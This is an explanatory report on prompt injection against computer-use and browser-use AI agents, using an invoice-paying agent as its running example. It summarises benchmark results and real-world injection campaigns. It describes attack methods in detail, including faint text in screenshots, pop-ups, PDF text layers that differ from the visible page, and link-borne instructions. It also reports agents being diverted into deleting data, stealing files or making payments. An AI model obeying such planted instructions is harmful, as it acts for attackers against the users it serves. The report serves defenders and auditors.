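# Screen-reading AI agents and instructions embedded in images and documents

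## How agents read screens and documents, and how text becomes an instruction

An AI agent is a program that gives a language model a goal, carries out the action the model proposes, returns the result and repeats until the model indicates that the task is finished. Such agents now operate ordinary desktop and web software through screenshots. They use vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text, including commands to click or type. These models also read scanned forms, PDFs and diagrams as images. Because they read any words in the images they receive, anyone who can put text on a page or screen can try to give the agent instructions.

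Suppose a wholesaler buys from suppliers in a dozen countries. Their invoices arrive by email as scans, in German, Polish, Arabic, Japanese and other languages. An agent opens each invoice, reads the supplier, amount, due date and bank account, and enters a payment in the company's web-based payment system. A clerk starts the job each morning and checks a sample of the results. The company wrote the agent's standing instructions, and the clerk wrote the day's request. The suppliers, or people posing as suppliers, wrote everything on the invoices.

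### One payment, step by step

The clerk asks the agent to enter the invoices in today's folder. The company's software sends that request to the model along with the system prompt, the standing instructions an agent's operator writes in advance. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the AI company's current documentation for letting its Claude models control a desktop, describes the next steps. The model requests a screenshot, which the company's program takes, usually on a virtual machine, and sends back. The model locates the first invoice in the image and returns a click as a pair of pixel coordinates. The program performs the click and sends a screenshot of the open invoice. Some rounds later, the payment form is on the screen, and the model returns the amount and the account number as text to type. No step after the clerk's request needs a person, and the loop ends when the model replies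 in ordinary prose without requesting another action.

AI agents gained the ability to click on a screen fairly recently. When Anthropic released its first version of this ability in October 2024, the software developer Simon Willison called support for screen coordinates the most important new feature, because earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models could not reliably locate the point on a screenshot where a program should click.

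Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, compress the loop into one line:

a_t = π(p, h_t, x_t)

At step t, the model π takes the prompt p (the system prompt plus the user's request), the history h_t of earlier screenshots and actions, and the current screenshot x_t, and returns the next action a_t. The history can keep an invoice the agent read at step 3 in the input at step 9, when the payment form fills the screen, so a sentence printed on the invoice can influence a click on a page where that sentence doesn't appear. How long the sentence stays in the input depends on how the operator manages the history. Each screenshot takes up roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens (the word fragments or image pieces that a model processes as units), and Anthropic tells operators of long runs to shrink their screenshots or drop the oldest.

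A single reply may contain several actions, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot, which together can complete a multistep operation in one turn. If the clerk's approval came only at the end of each turn, it could come after the payment, so Anthropic advises operators who want human confirmation to require it before each action. The operator has to shrink screenshots of a large screen to fit the model's image limit, but the model can then request a zoom on one region at full resolution. Small print that is unreadable in the overview may become readable in the zoom, so an auditor who looks only at the overview screenshots may miss text that the model received.

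### What computer-use and browser-use agents see

The agent in this walk-through is a computer-use agent, which receives only screenshots and acts by mouse and keyboard. A browser-use agent works inside web pages and also receives a list of the page's elements, taken from the page's code. In Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the list comes from the accessibility tree, the structured description of a page that browsers prepare for screen-reader software. Each link, button or text box becomes a line of text with a reference number, and the model can click an element by its number without working out where it is on the screen. *Snapshots*, from the documentation of the browser-automation tool Playwright, describes a variant that uses such a list instead of screenshots.

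The list often has no useful entry for interfaces drawn on a canvas, embedded video, remote desktops and frames from other websites, and Anthropic explains that the model then falls back on pixels. Similarly, the list may record that a scanned invoice in a web viewer is an image, but the invoice's words exist only as pixels. A company that builds its invoice agent on the browser tool is therefore still exposed to image-borne instructions, meaning injected instructions that reach the model as legible text in an image, and the tool adds a second route for injected instructions.

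That second route is text in the page's code that never shows on the screen. In an early test, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) found that instructions on a web page could steer the Bing chatbot in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser even when the user could not see them. A screenshot-only agent never receives such text. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) notes that attacks planted in a page's code therefore do not work on agents that rely on the rendered screen, and that tests built on such attacks reveal little about these agents.

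Cao and colleagues made their planted instructions visible, so the text appeared in both the screenshot and the page's code. They ran 306 cases on imitations of five services, including Amazon, Booking and an email client, and had three language models vote on whether each agent had attempted the planted task and whether it had completed it. On certain platforms, the planted text deceived computer-use agents at rates of up to 51% and browser-use agents at up to 100%. They separate the two types by what an agent can control (the whole computer, or only the browser), not by what it sees, and the agents they tested also differed in training and built-in defences, so the gap can't be attributed to the element list.

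### Two ways of reading text in an image

Either kind of agent has to convert an image of words into something a language model can use. The older method is optical character recognition (OCR), which converts text in an image into characters. *OCR-free Document Understanding Transformer* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual pipeline. One module finds the boxes of text on the page, a second turns each box into characters, and a third sorts the characters into fields such as item, price and total. A language model at the end of this pipeline receives only the characters, not the page image. Kim and colleagues object that good OCR takes a lot of computation, that off-the-shelf engines adapt poorly to new languages, and that misread characters carry errors into the later stages, a problem they consider worse in scripts such as Chinese and Korean.

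Their alternative, Donut, does not use OCR. An encoder cuts the page image into small patches and turns them into vectors, which are lists of numbers that summarise what the image contains. A decoder, which is a language model, then uses those vectors to write out the fields token by token. The model was first trained to reproduce the text of 11 million scanned English documents and two million synthetic pages in Chinese, Japanese, Korean and English. When sorting documents into 16 types, Donut took 752 milliseconds, while LayoutLMv2, an OCR-based rival, took 1,489. Both were about 95% accurate.

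Lee, Joshi and colleagues (2022) extended the idea from paper to screens in *Pix2Struct*. They trained a model on 80 million screenshots of web pages, with part of the text masked, to reproduce a simplified version of each page's code. For question answering, they drew the user's question as a header at the top of the image. This simplified the engineering, but it also put the user's request in the same image as the content being examined, with little except position to tell them apart.

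Current general-purpose models accept the user's words as text but read pictures in much the same way as Donut. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes three parts: a vision encoder, a small network that merges each 2 × 2 block of visual features into one visual token, and a large language model that processes visual and text tokens together. The developers extended OCR training to 29 more languages than the previous model covered and added data on how to operate desktop, mobile and web software. *Multimodal Approaches for Visually-Rich Document Type Classification* (2026) still divides document models into OCR-dependent and OCR-free, with Donut as a representative of the OCR-free group.

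The invoice agent should keep a conventional OCR engine because it needs to read account numbers accurately. OCR-free readers use their knowledge of language to guess text they cannot make out. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured this reliance by testing systems on pages of invented words made of random letters. PaddleOCR, a traditional pipeline, kept a precision of 89.5%, about five points below its score on ordinary text. Qwen2.5-VL 7B lost 51 points, and DeepSeek-OCR in its most economical mode fell from 88% to 20%. Bank account and invoice numbers are close to random strings, so an OCR-free model could enter a plausible but wrong digit even without an attacker. An invoice is easier to read than these test pages, since its one account number appears among ordinary words. Pipelines can also fail. MinerU, another pipeline in the study, scored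 under 10% because its detector treated the whole page as a single box.

OCR can also make a model more likely to follow instructions planted in a document than if it received the page as an image. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) planted instructions to append a marker to the answer or put the answer in a set format. Qwen3-VL-8B complied in 71% of cases when it received the document as text, 42% when it received an OCR transcript of the page image, despite misread letters, and 1% when it received the image itself. Images can still carry effective attacks, though. In the main experiment, the same model followed instructions in images to replace its answer with a fixed phrase 78% of the time. An OCR pipeline also gives the defender a transcript to filter before the language model receives it. With an OCR-free model, the defender has to run a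 separate OCR program to get a transcript, and that program may read the page differently from the model.

### Long text stored as pictures

Models receive text as images when someone scans a letter or a program captures a screen. Developers now also turn text into images to save tokens. In *DeepSeek-OCR*, Wei, Sun and Li (2025) built an encoder that splits a 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image into 4,096 patches and compresses those to 256 visual tokens. When a page held fewer than ten text tokens per visual token, their model recovered the text with about 97% precision. At twenty to one, precision dropped to about 60%.

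The savings are smaller in everyday use. In *When Does Optical Context Compression Pay Off?*, Ge (2026) chose settings that kept four general-purpose models within a few points of their accuracy on text, and found that images then reduced the input by a factor of only 1.13 to 1.97. The models also generated 1.5 to 3.5 times as much output when they read from images, mostly extra reasoning. For two of the five models in the study, images cost more than text on a reading-comprehension benchmark.

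The economics may therefore limit how far the practice spreads, but some systems already use it for agents' memories. *ScrapMem* (2026) lists three, AgentOCR, MemOCR and OCR-Memory, that store an agent's history as rendered pages. If an invoice agent stored its history this way, a sentence from a supplier's email could reappear weeks later in an image of the agent's own records. A filter that searches only text would miss it, and unless the software keeps a separate record of the source, nothing in the image would show that a supplier wrote it.

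### Prompt injection and the missing boundary

Prompt injection is an instruction planted in content that a model should only read, so that the model acts for the attacker instead of the user. Before 2023, the term mostly described users typing requests that made a model abandon its task or reveal its hidden instructions. Greshake and colleagues showed, on Bing's chatbot and on test applications built on GPT-4, that an attacker other than the user could leave instructions in material that someone else's application would later retrieve. They named this indirect prompt injection and compared processing retrieved text to executing arbitrary code. They also built an early example of a prompt hidden in an image, because they expected that models that could process images would be open to the same attack.

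Text in a document can become an instruction because a language model receives commands and data through a single channel. Conventional software can keep the two separate, as when a database stores a customer's name as a value and never executes it. In a language model, the system prompt, the clerk's request and the pixels of the invoice all become vectors in one sequence, and the model computes each next token from the whole sequence. A marker such as "untrusted document begins here" is just more input. Developers train models to rank the operator's and the user's words above text from documents (an instruction hierarchy), but this creates a tendency that the architecture doesn't enforce. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes follows commands found in web pages or images even when they conflict with the user's instructions.

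Commands can be harder to isolate in images than in text. Liu and colleagues used the open weights of Qwen3-VL-8B to stop the rest of the input from drawing on the positions that held a planted command. When the command was in text, the share of replies that reproduced the requested marker exactly fell from 91% to zero. When it was in an image, the share fell only from 53% to 47%, because the vision encoder had already spread the command into the visual tokens for other parts of the page. Only blocking the entire page brought the rate to zero. The experiment covers one small model and harmless commands. If larger models behave the same way, a defender cannot cut a command out of a page image once the encoder has processed it, and would have to remove it from the pixels beforehand or discard the page.

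Liu and colleagues also supply a notation in which the goal of a defence is easy to state. S is the system policy, here the company's standing instructions. Q is the user's question, here the clerk's request. D is the external document, the invoice, and A is an instruction that an attacker inserts into it. The attacker controls only the document. With M for the model and ⊕ for insertion, the company wants

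M(S, Q, D ⊕ A) = M(S, Q, D)

so that the answer, and above all the payment, comes out the same with and without A. The equality need not hold word for word. Models vary from run to run, and an agent that adds a warning about a suspicious sentence has done nothing wrong.

The agent can't tell A from D by grammar, because a genuine invoice also contains imperatives, such as "pay within 30 days", "quote this reference" and "use this account". The agent should act on those, because the clerk asked it to pay invoices. It should not act on a line that tells it to skip the company's check on new bank details, because neither the company nor the clerk authorised that. To tell the two apart, the model has to compare the meaning of each line with S and Q. The equation does not cover fraud in which a criminal prints a false account number on a convincing invoice. In that case D itself is false and the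 agent does what the clerk asked, so even a perfect defence against injection would let the payment through.

### Jailbreaks and invisible pixel changes

Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce content that its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for making a bomb, and the person who does it is usually the user. In an injection, the user is the victim, and the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. The output may look harmless, because a payment of 4,180 euros looks the same whether the clerk or an attacker caused it. Cao and colleagues observe that most guard models, the separate models that screen inputs and outputs, are designed to catch jailbreaks and do not stop an agent from carrying out a malicious task that resembles normal use. A vendor's low jailbreak rate is therefore weak evidence that an invoice agent is safe.

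Some attacks on images contain no words. Du and colleagues cite WebInject, in which an attacker who controls a website makes imperceptible changes to the pixels of the rendered page that push an agent towards a chosen action. The attacker needs the target model or a stand-in to compute these changes, because they exploit the model's numerical behaviour. An OCR program finds no text in them to transcribe. Attacks that use legible text exploit the agent's ability to read, and they take no technical skill. Cao and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew neither the user's task nor how the agent worked. A printed sentence also survives photocopying and scanning, which faint pixel patterns may not. Pale or tiny print at the foot of an invoice, which a busy clerk would overlook, is still an image-borne instruction if the model can read it.

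## Checking web pages and application screens for text an attacker can write

An invoice has one author, but the screens where the agent finds and pays it show text from dozens of people, some of them strangers to the wholesaler. A deployer can find where an image-borne instruction could enter by opening every screen the agent will visit, listing the regions that show text, and working out who can write in each one and whether the user would notice.

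The list has to go region by region because honest websites display strangers' text. *Prismata* (2026), which proposes a defence for web agents, calls the resulting attack cross-site prompting. According to Promptfoo's *LLM Security Database*, a software vendor's catalogue of published attacks, the hostile text can sit in reviews, posts, seller listings, advertisements or content embedded from elsewhere. Desktop programs add file names, window titles and notifications. For the invoice agent, part of the list might look like this:

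| Region | Who can write there | Would the clerk notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Sender names and subject lines in the inbox | Anyone who knows the address | Perhaps, on a morning when the clerk opens the inbox |
| Body of an email | Anyone who knows the address | Rarely, since the agent opens the mail |
| Menus and labels in the payment system | The software's vendor | Yes |
| Supplier name and payment reference in the payment system | The supplier, because the agent copied them from an invoice | Unlikely, because they look like the company's own records |
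| Chat notification in a corner of the desktop | Colleagues, plus any outside contacts the chat program admits | Only within the few seconds it stays up |
| Advertisement on a supplier's website | Whoever buys the space | No, people have learned to ignore advertisements |

An outsider chose the supplier's name shown in the payment system. This is easy to overlook because the company owns the software and no outsider can log in to it.

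Whether the user would notice an attack matters only if the user is watching the screen. Zhang, Yu and Yang (2025), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, deliberately made their attacks conspicuous, arguing that visibility to people doesn't matter when an agent works with little or no supervision. The clerk in the example checks a sample of finished payments and never sees most of the screens. For that deployment, who can write in a region of the screen should count for more than how visible the text is.

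### Pop-ups and advertisements

Zhang and colleagues placed clickable pop-ups on the screens of OSWorld, which tests agents on a virtual desktop, and VisualWebArena, which tests them on imitation websites. The agents ran on GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When a pop-up was on the screen, the agents clicked it in an average of 92.7% of steps in OSWorld and 73.1% in VisualWebArena. The test software discarded these clicks and let the task go on, so they did no harm beyond lost time. But the lost time was enough that no agent finished more than 10% of the OSWorld tasks with pop-ups present, although the best had finished 58% without them.

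All five models date from 2024, so the headline rates are out of date. The variations on the experiment are more useful because they show what the pop-ups exploited. In the standard version, the pop-up paraphrased the user's request, which a real attacker would seldom know. When the researchers replaced the paraphrase with a guess based on the rest of the screen, the click rate of GPT-4 Turbo working from desktop screenshots fell from 93.3% to 53.9%, and that of GPT-4o on the websites fell from 62.1% to 8.0%. An attacker who targets the invoice agent wouldn't have to guess much, since anyone who sends an invoice to a payments address knows what the recipient intends to do with it.

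GPT-4 Turbo clicked on a fake virus warning, which an attacker can write without knowing anything about the user, at 90.0% of steps when it saw only screenshots. When the model also received a list of the elements on the screen, the rate was 58.3%, and for GPT-4o on the websites it was 1.1%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that safety training on text helped once the warning also arrived as text.

Older agents avoided some pop-ups only because they couldn't aim their clicks. GPT-4 Turbo, working from screenshots, clicked on the pop-up at only 11.3% of steps when its text didn't include its position. Computer-use models can now find a button from its appearance, so a deployer shouldn't count on that protection. Labelling the pop-up as an advertisement helped a little, reducing clicks from 93.3% to 66.5% for the screenshot agent and from 62.1% to 56.7% on the websites.

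Researchers disagree about how many attackers could put a pop-up in front of an agent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could buy advertising space, exploit a flaw that lets outsiders run scripts on someone else's site, or email a clickable image. In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) object to tests that give the attacker control of a whole page, because someone who controls a shop's checkout form can collect credit card numbers without hijacking an agent. The objection is fair for a payment system that carries no advertising, where an attacker who can display a pop-up has already broken in. It is weaker for an agent that browses shops or news sites, because advertising space there is for sale.

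### Emails and chat messages

In VPI-Bench, introduced in the previous section, Cao and colleagues planted text in pop-up advertisements on their copies of Amazon, Booking and BBC News, in chat messages on Messenger, and in emails in the mail client. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the agent attempted the planted task, followed by the percentage in which it completed the task, both averaged over three runs.

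| Service and route | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser-use | GPT-5, browser-use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, pop-up | 5.6 / 4.4 | 47.8 / 31.7 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 96.5 |
| Booking, pop-up | 17.8 / 12.2 | 59.4 / 36.7 | 100 / 98.3 | 100 / 84.2 |
| BBC News, pop-up | 1.1 / 0.0 | 19.4 / 16.7 | 100 / 96.5 | 100 / 96.5 |
| Messenger, chat | 53.9 / 51.3 | 59.0 / 46.2 | 23.3 / 16.7 | 80.0 / 76.7 |
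| Email | 46.2 / 44.9 | 38.5 / 37.2 | 41.7 / 36.7 | 56.7 / 50.0 |

It is safer to compare routes within a column than to compare columns, because the computer-use and browser-use agents ran on different cases. Of the 306 cases, 71.6% required access to the whole computer and the rest only a browser. The order of the routes from most to least dangerous varies between columns. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as a computer-use agent, resisted most pop-ups but gave in to about half of the messages. In contrast, all six models that Cao and colleagues ran as browser-use agents attempted the planted task in at least 94% of the pop-up cases, and in fewer of the chat and email cases. All these models are from 2024 and 2025, so a deployer would have to repeat the test on the model in use.

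The two computer-use agents seldom spotted the attack when it came by email, recognising it in fewer than 16% of cases. One likely reason is that emails often contain requests. Cao and colleagues tested this by changing the user's task while keeping the service the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the planted task in 96.7% of cases when the user asked it to reply to emails, but in 16.7% when the user asked only for a summary. Replying already involves writing and sending messages, so sending one more fits the task. The invoice agent is closer to the replying case because it opens emails to carry out the requests in them.

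The position of the hostile message made no consistent difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more vulnerable when the message came late in the run, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more vulnerable when it came early. Attack success rates stayed high in both positions, so an operator can't make the inbox safe by having the agent read only the newest items.

### Posts, comments and shared files

An attacker needs only an account to post on a forum or a code-hosting site. WASP, by Evtimov and colleagues, reproduces that situation on copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site where programmers keep and discuss code. The attacker can open an issue or write a post or a comment, but cannot change the layout or anyone else's text. WASP combines 21 attacker goals, such as deleting a project or changing the account's email address, with two harmless user tasks and two ways of writing the injection, for a total of 84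 cases.

Evtimov and colleagues measured attack success in two ways. A language model judged whether the agent had been diverted from the user's task, and a fixed rule checked whether the site ended up in the state the attacker wanted. Without an added warning in the system prompt, between 32% and 86% of the attacks diverted the agent, but at most 17% reached the attacker's goal. The diverted agents often clicked on the wrong thing or returned to the user's request, which the researchers called "security by incompetence". The models they tested (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1 and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet) have all been superseded, and the gap between diversion and completion is the most outdated of their results.

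*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) traces attacks from a web page to the user's own machine, using a virtual Linux desktop connected to copies of a forum, a chat program and a file-sharing service. A user asks for help with something like installing software, the agent looks up the steps online, and a comment, message or shared file adds a harmful step. Combining nine user tasks, 24 attacker goals and four variants of wording gave 864 cases. The agents worked from screenshots and started on the page with the planted text. Scripts then checked the machine for damage, and an attack counted as successful if it worked in at least one of three runs.

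By that measure, the attacks succeeded in 66.2% of cases against GPT-4o and 42.9% against the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Against OpenAI's Operator agent, they succeeded in 30.9% of cases if the user dismissed every warning and 7.6% if the user heeded its built-in checks.

Attacks with the same harmful goals worked best through chat. The difference was clearest for file theft, which no agent completed from the forum or the file-sharing service, although GPT-4o attempted it in 88% of the forum cases. Through the chat program, the completion rate reached 33%. Liao and colleagues suggest that agents may trust a direct message more than a public comment, and that a chat window makes it easy and natural to send something. Their design can't separate these two explanations. The second is more practical for an audit because it gives auditors a reason to check what the agent can do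 from a screen as well as who can write on it.

The tests of newer models used the 50 cases that had worked best against the earlier agents, and each agent had to find its own way to the planted text. The attacks succeeded in 50% of cases against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 60% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 83% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 50% against Claude Opus 4.6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to reach the planted text in 15 of the 50 cases and failed to finish the harmful task in another seven. Opus 4.6 never failed in either way, and avoided the attack in 25 cases by recognising the injection. An agent this competent is no longer protected by its own mistakes, so all its safety has to come from refusing. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.6, so its 50% rate should not be taken as the rate for current products.

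None of these experiments tested product reviews. A review, like a forum comment, is a stranger's text on a trusted page, so the forum results are the closest evidence. Desktop programs outside the browser have had less attention. *OS-Harm* sets 150 tasks in an email client, a code editor, a browser and other programs. Only some of the tasks involve injection, and in those it found 2025 models "relatively vulnerable" to fixed, unadapted injections.

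### Text too faint for people to see

Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, let users take a screenshot of a web page and ask its assistant about it. In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib of Brave, which makes a competing browser, demonstrated an attack on this feature in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*. They put instructions into an image in a colour so close to the background that a person would see an empty patch. The assistant extracted the instructions from the screenshot and carried them out with its browser tools. Comet's code is not public, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a separate OCR program or the model itself had read the text.

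A screenshot stores colours as numbers, so it records colour differences too slight for people to see. The demonstration proves that this attack was possible in one product at one time. It doesn't give a success rate, and a deployer would have to test the current version.

Chaikin and Sahib also examined Fellou, another AI browser, which showed some resistance to hidden instructions but followed visible ones. When a user asked Fellou to go to a website, it sent the site's content to its model, so the user had no chance to look at the page first.

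Part of the visibility check can be automated for ordinary web pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a study of live websites, loaded each page in a browser, waited 30 seconds for its scripts to finish, found the suspicious text in the page's code and checked how the browser displayed it. The text counted as invisible if, for example, it was tiny, clipped, covered by another element or too close in colour to its background. A deployer could run the same check on the sites an agent visits most. The check starts from text in the code, so it doesn't cover words that exist only inside an image, where Brave's researchers had put their instructions.

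### Link destinations and hidden elements

A screenshot shows a link's text but not its destination, so a computer-use agent usually learns where the link leads only after clicking, if the address bar shows enough of the address. In half of WASP's cases, the attacker's post showed only an invitation to follow a link, and the instruction was in the link's address. Working from screenshots, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was diverted by 86% of these posts, compared with 31% of the posts that stated the instruction openly. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 81% and 26%. Yet both models completed slightly fewer of the link attacks than of the open ones, which Evtimov and colleagues think is because the screenshot cut off part of the long address. The completion rates rest on at most three successes out of 42 cases, so only the difference in diversion is reliable. That difference is large, and it means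 that a screenshot-only agent will follow a harmless-looking link without being able to check where it leads.

A browser-use agent has the opposite problem, because its element list can contain text that no person sees. The accessibility tree includes written descriptions of pictures and text that the page's author has moved off the screen or made transparent. It normally leaves out code comments, metadata and elements set not to display. An agent or search tool that downloads the raw page gets all of this text. A deployer therefore needs to know which representation the agent receives, because "it reads the page's code" could describe either one.

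In the pop-up study, Zhang and colleagues emptied the hidden description attached to each pop-up but kept the picture. The click rate for agents with an element list then fell from 91.8% to 68.1% on the desktop and from 62.1% to 42.9% on the websites.

VPI-Bench can't show whether the element list itself makes an agent more vulnerable, and experiments that hold the model constant don't suggest that it does. In WASP, planted text diverted GPT-4o in 32% of cases when it had only the element list, and in 43% when it also had a screenshot. In RedTeamCUA, giving agents the accessibility tree instead of screenshots could lower the attack success rate, but agents also completed fewer legitimate tasks.

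### Why rates from different benchmarks cannot be compared

Three of these studies tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a computer-use agent. It completed the attacker's goal in 3.6% of cases in WASP, 17% to 46% in VPI-Bench, depending on the service, and 42.9% in RedTeamCUA's full set. Much of the spread comes from differences in how the teams set up their tests and counted successful attacks.

Zhang and colleagues counted clicks, while the other studies counted completed harm, and a click may not lead to harm. Their 92.7% is also a share of steps rather than tasks. The software ignored each click and left the pop-up in place, so an agent could click on it again at the next step and add to the total. A real attacker needs only one click, so the share of tasks in which an attack would have succeeded could be higher or lower than 92.7%.

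Repeated runs matter as well. Cao and colleagues averaged three runs, while Liao and colleagues counted a case as lost if any of three runs went wrong. If an attack works with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that it works at least once is

P = 1 − (1 − p)³

If one success in three runs is enough to count, an attack that works one time in five scores 49%. RedTeamCUA's 42.9% means a success rate per run of about 17% if all cases are equally hard, and up to 42.9% if the same attacks succeed every time. Liao and colleagues found that some attacks succeeded in all three runs, so the true rate is somewhere in between. Counting any success suits a deployer whose agent will meet the same trick every day, because the attacker also gets many tries.

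Where an agent starts can double the attack success rate. In RedTeamCUA's 50 selected cases, attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded every time when it started on the page with the planted text, and half the time when it had to find the page. Those 50 were the cases, out of 864, where attacks had worked best, so the 83% for Opus 4.5 applies to attacks already known to work well, not to attacks in general.

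The studies also differ in how much the attacker knew about the user's request. The attacker knew the request in WASP's main results and in the pop-up study. In RedTeamCUA, the planted text fitted a request the attacker could expect, and in VPI-Bench the attacker knew nothing about the request.

Benchmarks also differ in how they judge what the agent did. RedTeamCUA uses scripts that check for a deleted file or a stopped service. VPI-Bench uses a vote among language models, which agreed with human labels in 98% of cases on whether the agent had attempted the task and in 95% on whether it had completed it. OS-Harm's automated judge scored 0.79 for agreement with people on safety, where 1 is full agreement. Liao and colleagues object to such judges in principle, because a model that reads the record of an attack also reads the injected text and may be manipulated by it.

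Attack success rates are therefore useful for comparing models or routes within one study, but they don't predict how often a given product will fail. A vendor who quotes a single rate should be able to say what counted as success, over how many tries and from what starting point.

### Hostile pages on the open web

Attackers have begun to plant instructions on real websites, so far mostly in crude ways. In April 2026 Google described a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of two to three billion web pages each month. Google's researchers looked for typical injection phrases, had a model classify the results and checked the remainder by hand. Many hits were articles about prompt injection. The real injections were mainly pranks, attempts to promote a business, notes to AI summarisers and efforts to keep AI agents away. A small number were meant to steal data or delete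 files, and none of these were sophisticated. The number of malicious injections grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The search covered only page text, and the archive leaves out most social media.

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, classified injections by how they reached the reader. Of the injections detected, 37.8% were plain visible text, often in a page footer where few visitors look. These would appear in a screenshot once the agent had scrolled down. The next most common methods hid the text in the page's code, either as values attached to elements (19.8%) or with styling that stops the browser from drawing it (16.9%). A computer-use agent would never receive text hidden in these ways. Several injections were meant to get money. Text on one page instructed agents to send 5,000 dollars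 to an online payment account, and text on another instructed them to buy running shoes.

The most elaborate page advertised military glasses and targeted AI systems that review advertisements. It contained 24 attempts to get the advertisement approved. One used text drawn as pixels on a canvas, which a tool would need OCR or something similar to read. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed review system.

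In July 2026 the trade press covered *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a report by the security company Zscaler on two campaigns. One used a site that posed as documentation for a Python library and had manipulated search results so that coding agents would find it. Hidden page text and metadata presented a payment of about three dollars as the routine way to fix an error. Zscaler built an agent with browsing and payment tools and no spending limit, and ran it on the site with 26 models. Four made the payment: two Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

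The other campaign impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to tell models to treat the fake site as the official one. Two of the 26 models did so under some conditions, but none did when the agent also had the genuine site's address and content.

Nobody has shown that an agent outside a laboratory made the payment. SC Media reported that the attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but never the small sum requested on the page. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told the magazine that attackers may deliberately keep such prices low to avoid triggering fraud alerts or exceeding agents' spending limits. The site offered human visitors the same purchase, so even a matching payment would not have proved that an agent made it.

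Adding up the reported cases would count at least one operation twice, because the running-shoe site that Unit 42 described in March is among the related sites that Zscaler traced to the fake documentation.

Apart from the text drawn on a canvas, everything in these reports was text in a page's code, some of it visible and some not. The visible text is the immediate concern for an agent that sees only screenshots. How often attackers put instructions into photographs, banners or other image files remains unknown. Google searched an archive of text, so it would have missed any words inside images.

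## Checking scanned forms, PDFs, photographs and diagrams

A supplier who sends an invoice controls the whole file, which can contain more than the page the clerk sees. To find where text could be hidden, an auditor needs to compare what a person sees, what the text extractor outputs and what the model receives. An attacker could use any difference among the three to give the agent text that the clerk doesn't see.

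For the first version, the auditor opens the file in the program the clerk uses and looks at every page at normal size. For the second, the auditor saves the output of the extractor that the live system runs, because another extractor may return different text. The third is the request sent to the model, with every image at its final size. A company that uploads whole PDFs to a vendor's service can't see that request, because the vendor's software prepares it. The auditor has to infer it from the model's answers to harmless test files.

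The three versions will rarely match letter for letter. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, give a rule for deciding which differences matter. V(D) is the set of claims a person can see in document D, and X_e(D) is the set that extractor e returns. A claim is material if adding, removing or contradicting it would change the result of the task. Extraction is sound if X_e(D) contains no material claim that V(D) lacks or contradicts. It is complete if it omits nothing from V(D) whose absence would change that result. On an invoice, one wrong digit in the account number is material, but a misread slogan isn't.

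This comparison doesn't catch an instruction in ordinary black type, because the instruction appears in all three versions. The auditor still has to ask who could have written the visible text, just as they would for the regions of a screen.

### PDFs whose text disagrees with the page

A PDF contains commands for drawing shapes on a page. It can also contain separate information about which letters the shapes stand for, so that people can search the text, copy it or have it read aloud. The PDF standard doesn't require the two to agree. Liu and Ming searched for ways the two can differ and confirmed 25, which fall into four families.

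| Family | What a person sees | What an extractor may return |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced text (3 ways) | Ordinary words | Other words, which the file declares to be the meaning of the visible ones |
| Hidden text (11 ways) | Nothing, because the text is white, transparent, tiny, covered or off the page | The hidden words |
| Changed order (3 ways) | Words in a sensible order | The same words in a different order |
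| Incomplete font information (8 ways) | Ordinary words | Wrong characters, because extractors fill the gap in different ways |

All 16 PDF programs and libraries in the study returned text that didn't match the page in some of the 25 cases. Adobe Acrobat did so in nine cases and the open-source library PDFium in 22.

Liu and Ming then sent test documents to seven commercial AI services that were current in March 2026 and asked for a summary or a short answer. They counted a service as exposed to a trick if, in at least one of ten calls, the model reported the planted statement as part of the document. Gemini 3 was exposed to 12 of the 25 tricks and GPT-5.4 to 21, with the other five services in between. Most tricks that worked did so in at least eight of the ten calls. When the researchers removed the tricks from the same documents, none of 1,260 runs produced the planted statement.

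The planted text consisted of false statements, not commands, so the experiment shows what reaches a model but not whether the model would obey a command that arrived the same way. A false statement may still be enough to misdirect a payment. If an invoice shows the supplier's usual account number on the page but a thief's in the text layer, an agent can pay the thief while following its instructions.

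The software that prepares the file mattered more than the model. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 differ widely in capability, yet the same 15 tricks worked on all three. On GPT-5.4, 21 tricks worked through OpenAI's API and 17 through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Deployers therefore have to test the model through the service their agent will use, and can't rely on results for a model of the same name on another service.

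Document length can change the result too. On Gemini's chat website, none of the 25 tricks worked in files of one, 40 or 80 pages, which suggests the service was converting the pages to images. In a 120-page file with the planted text on the last page, 21 worked. Liu and Ming suspect the service switches to text extraction for long documents to save money. The user saw no notice of a switch, so the auditor should test a file as long as the longest one the agent will receive.

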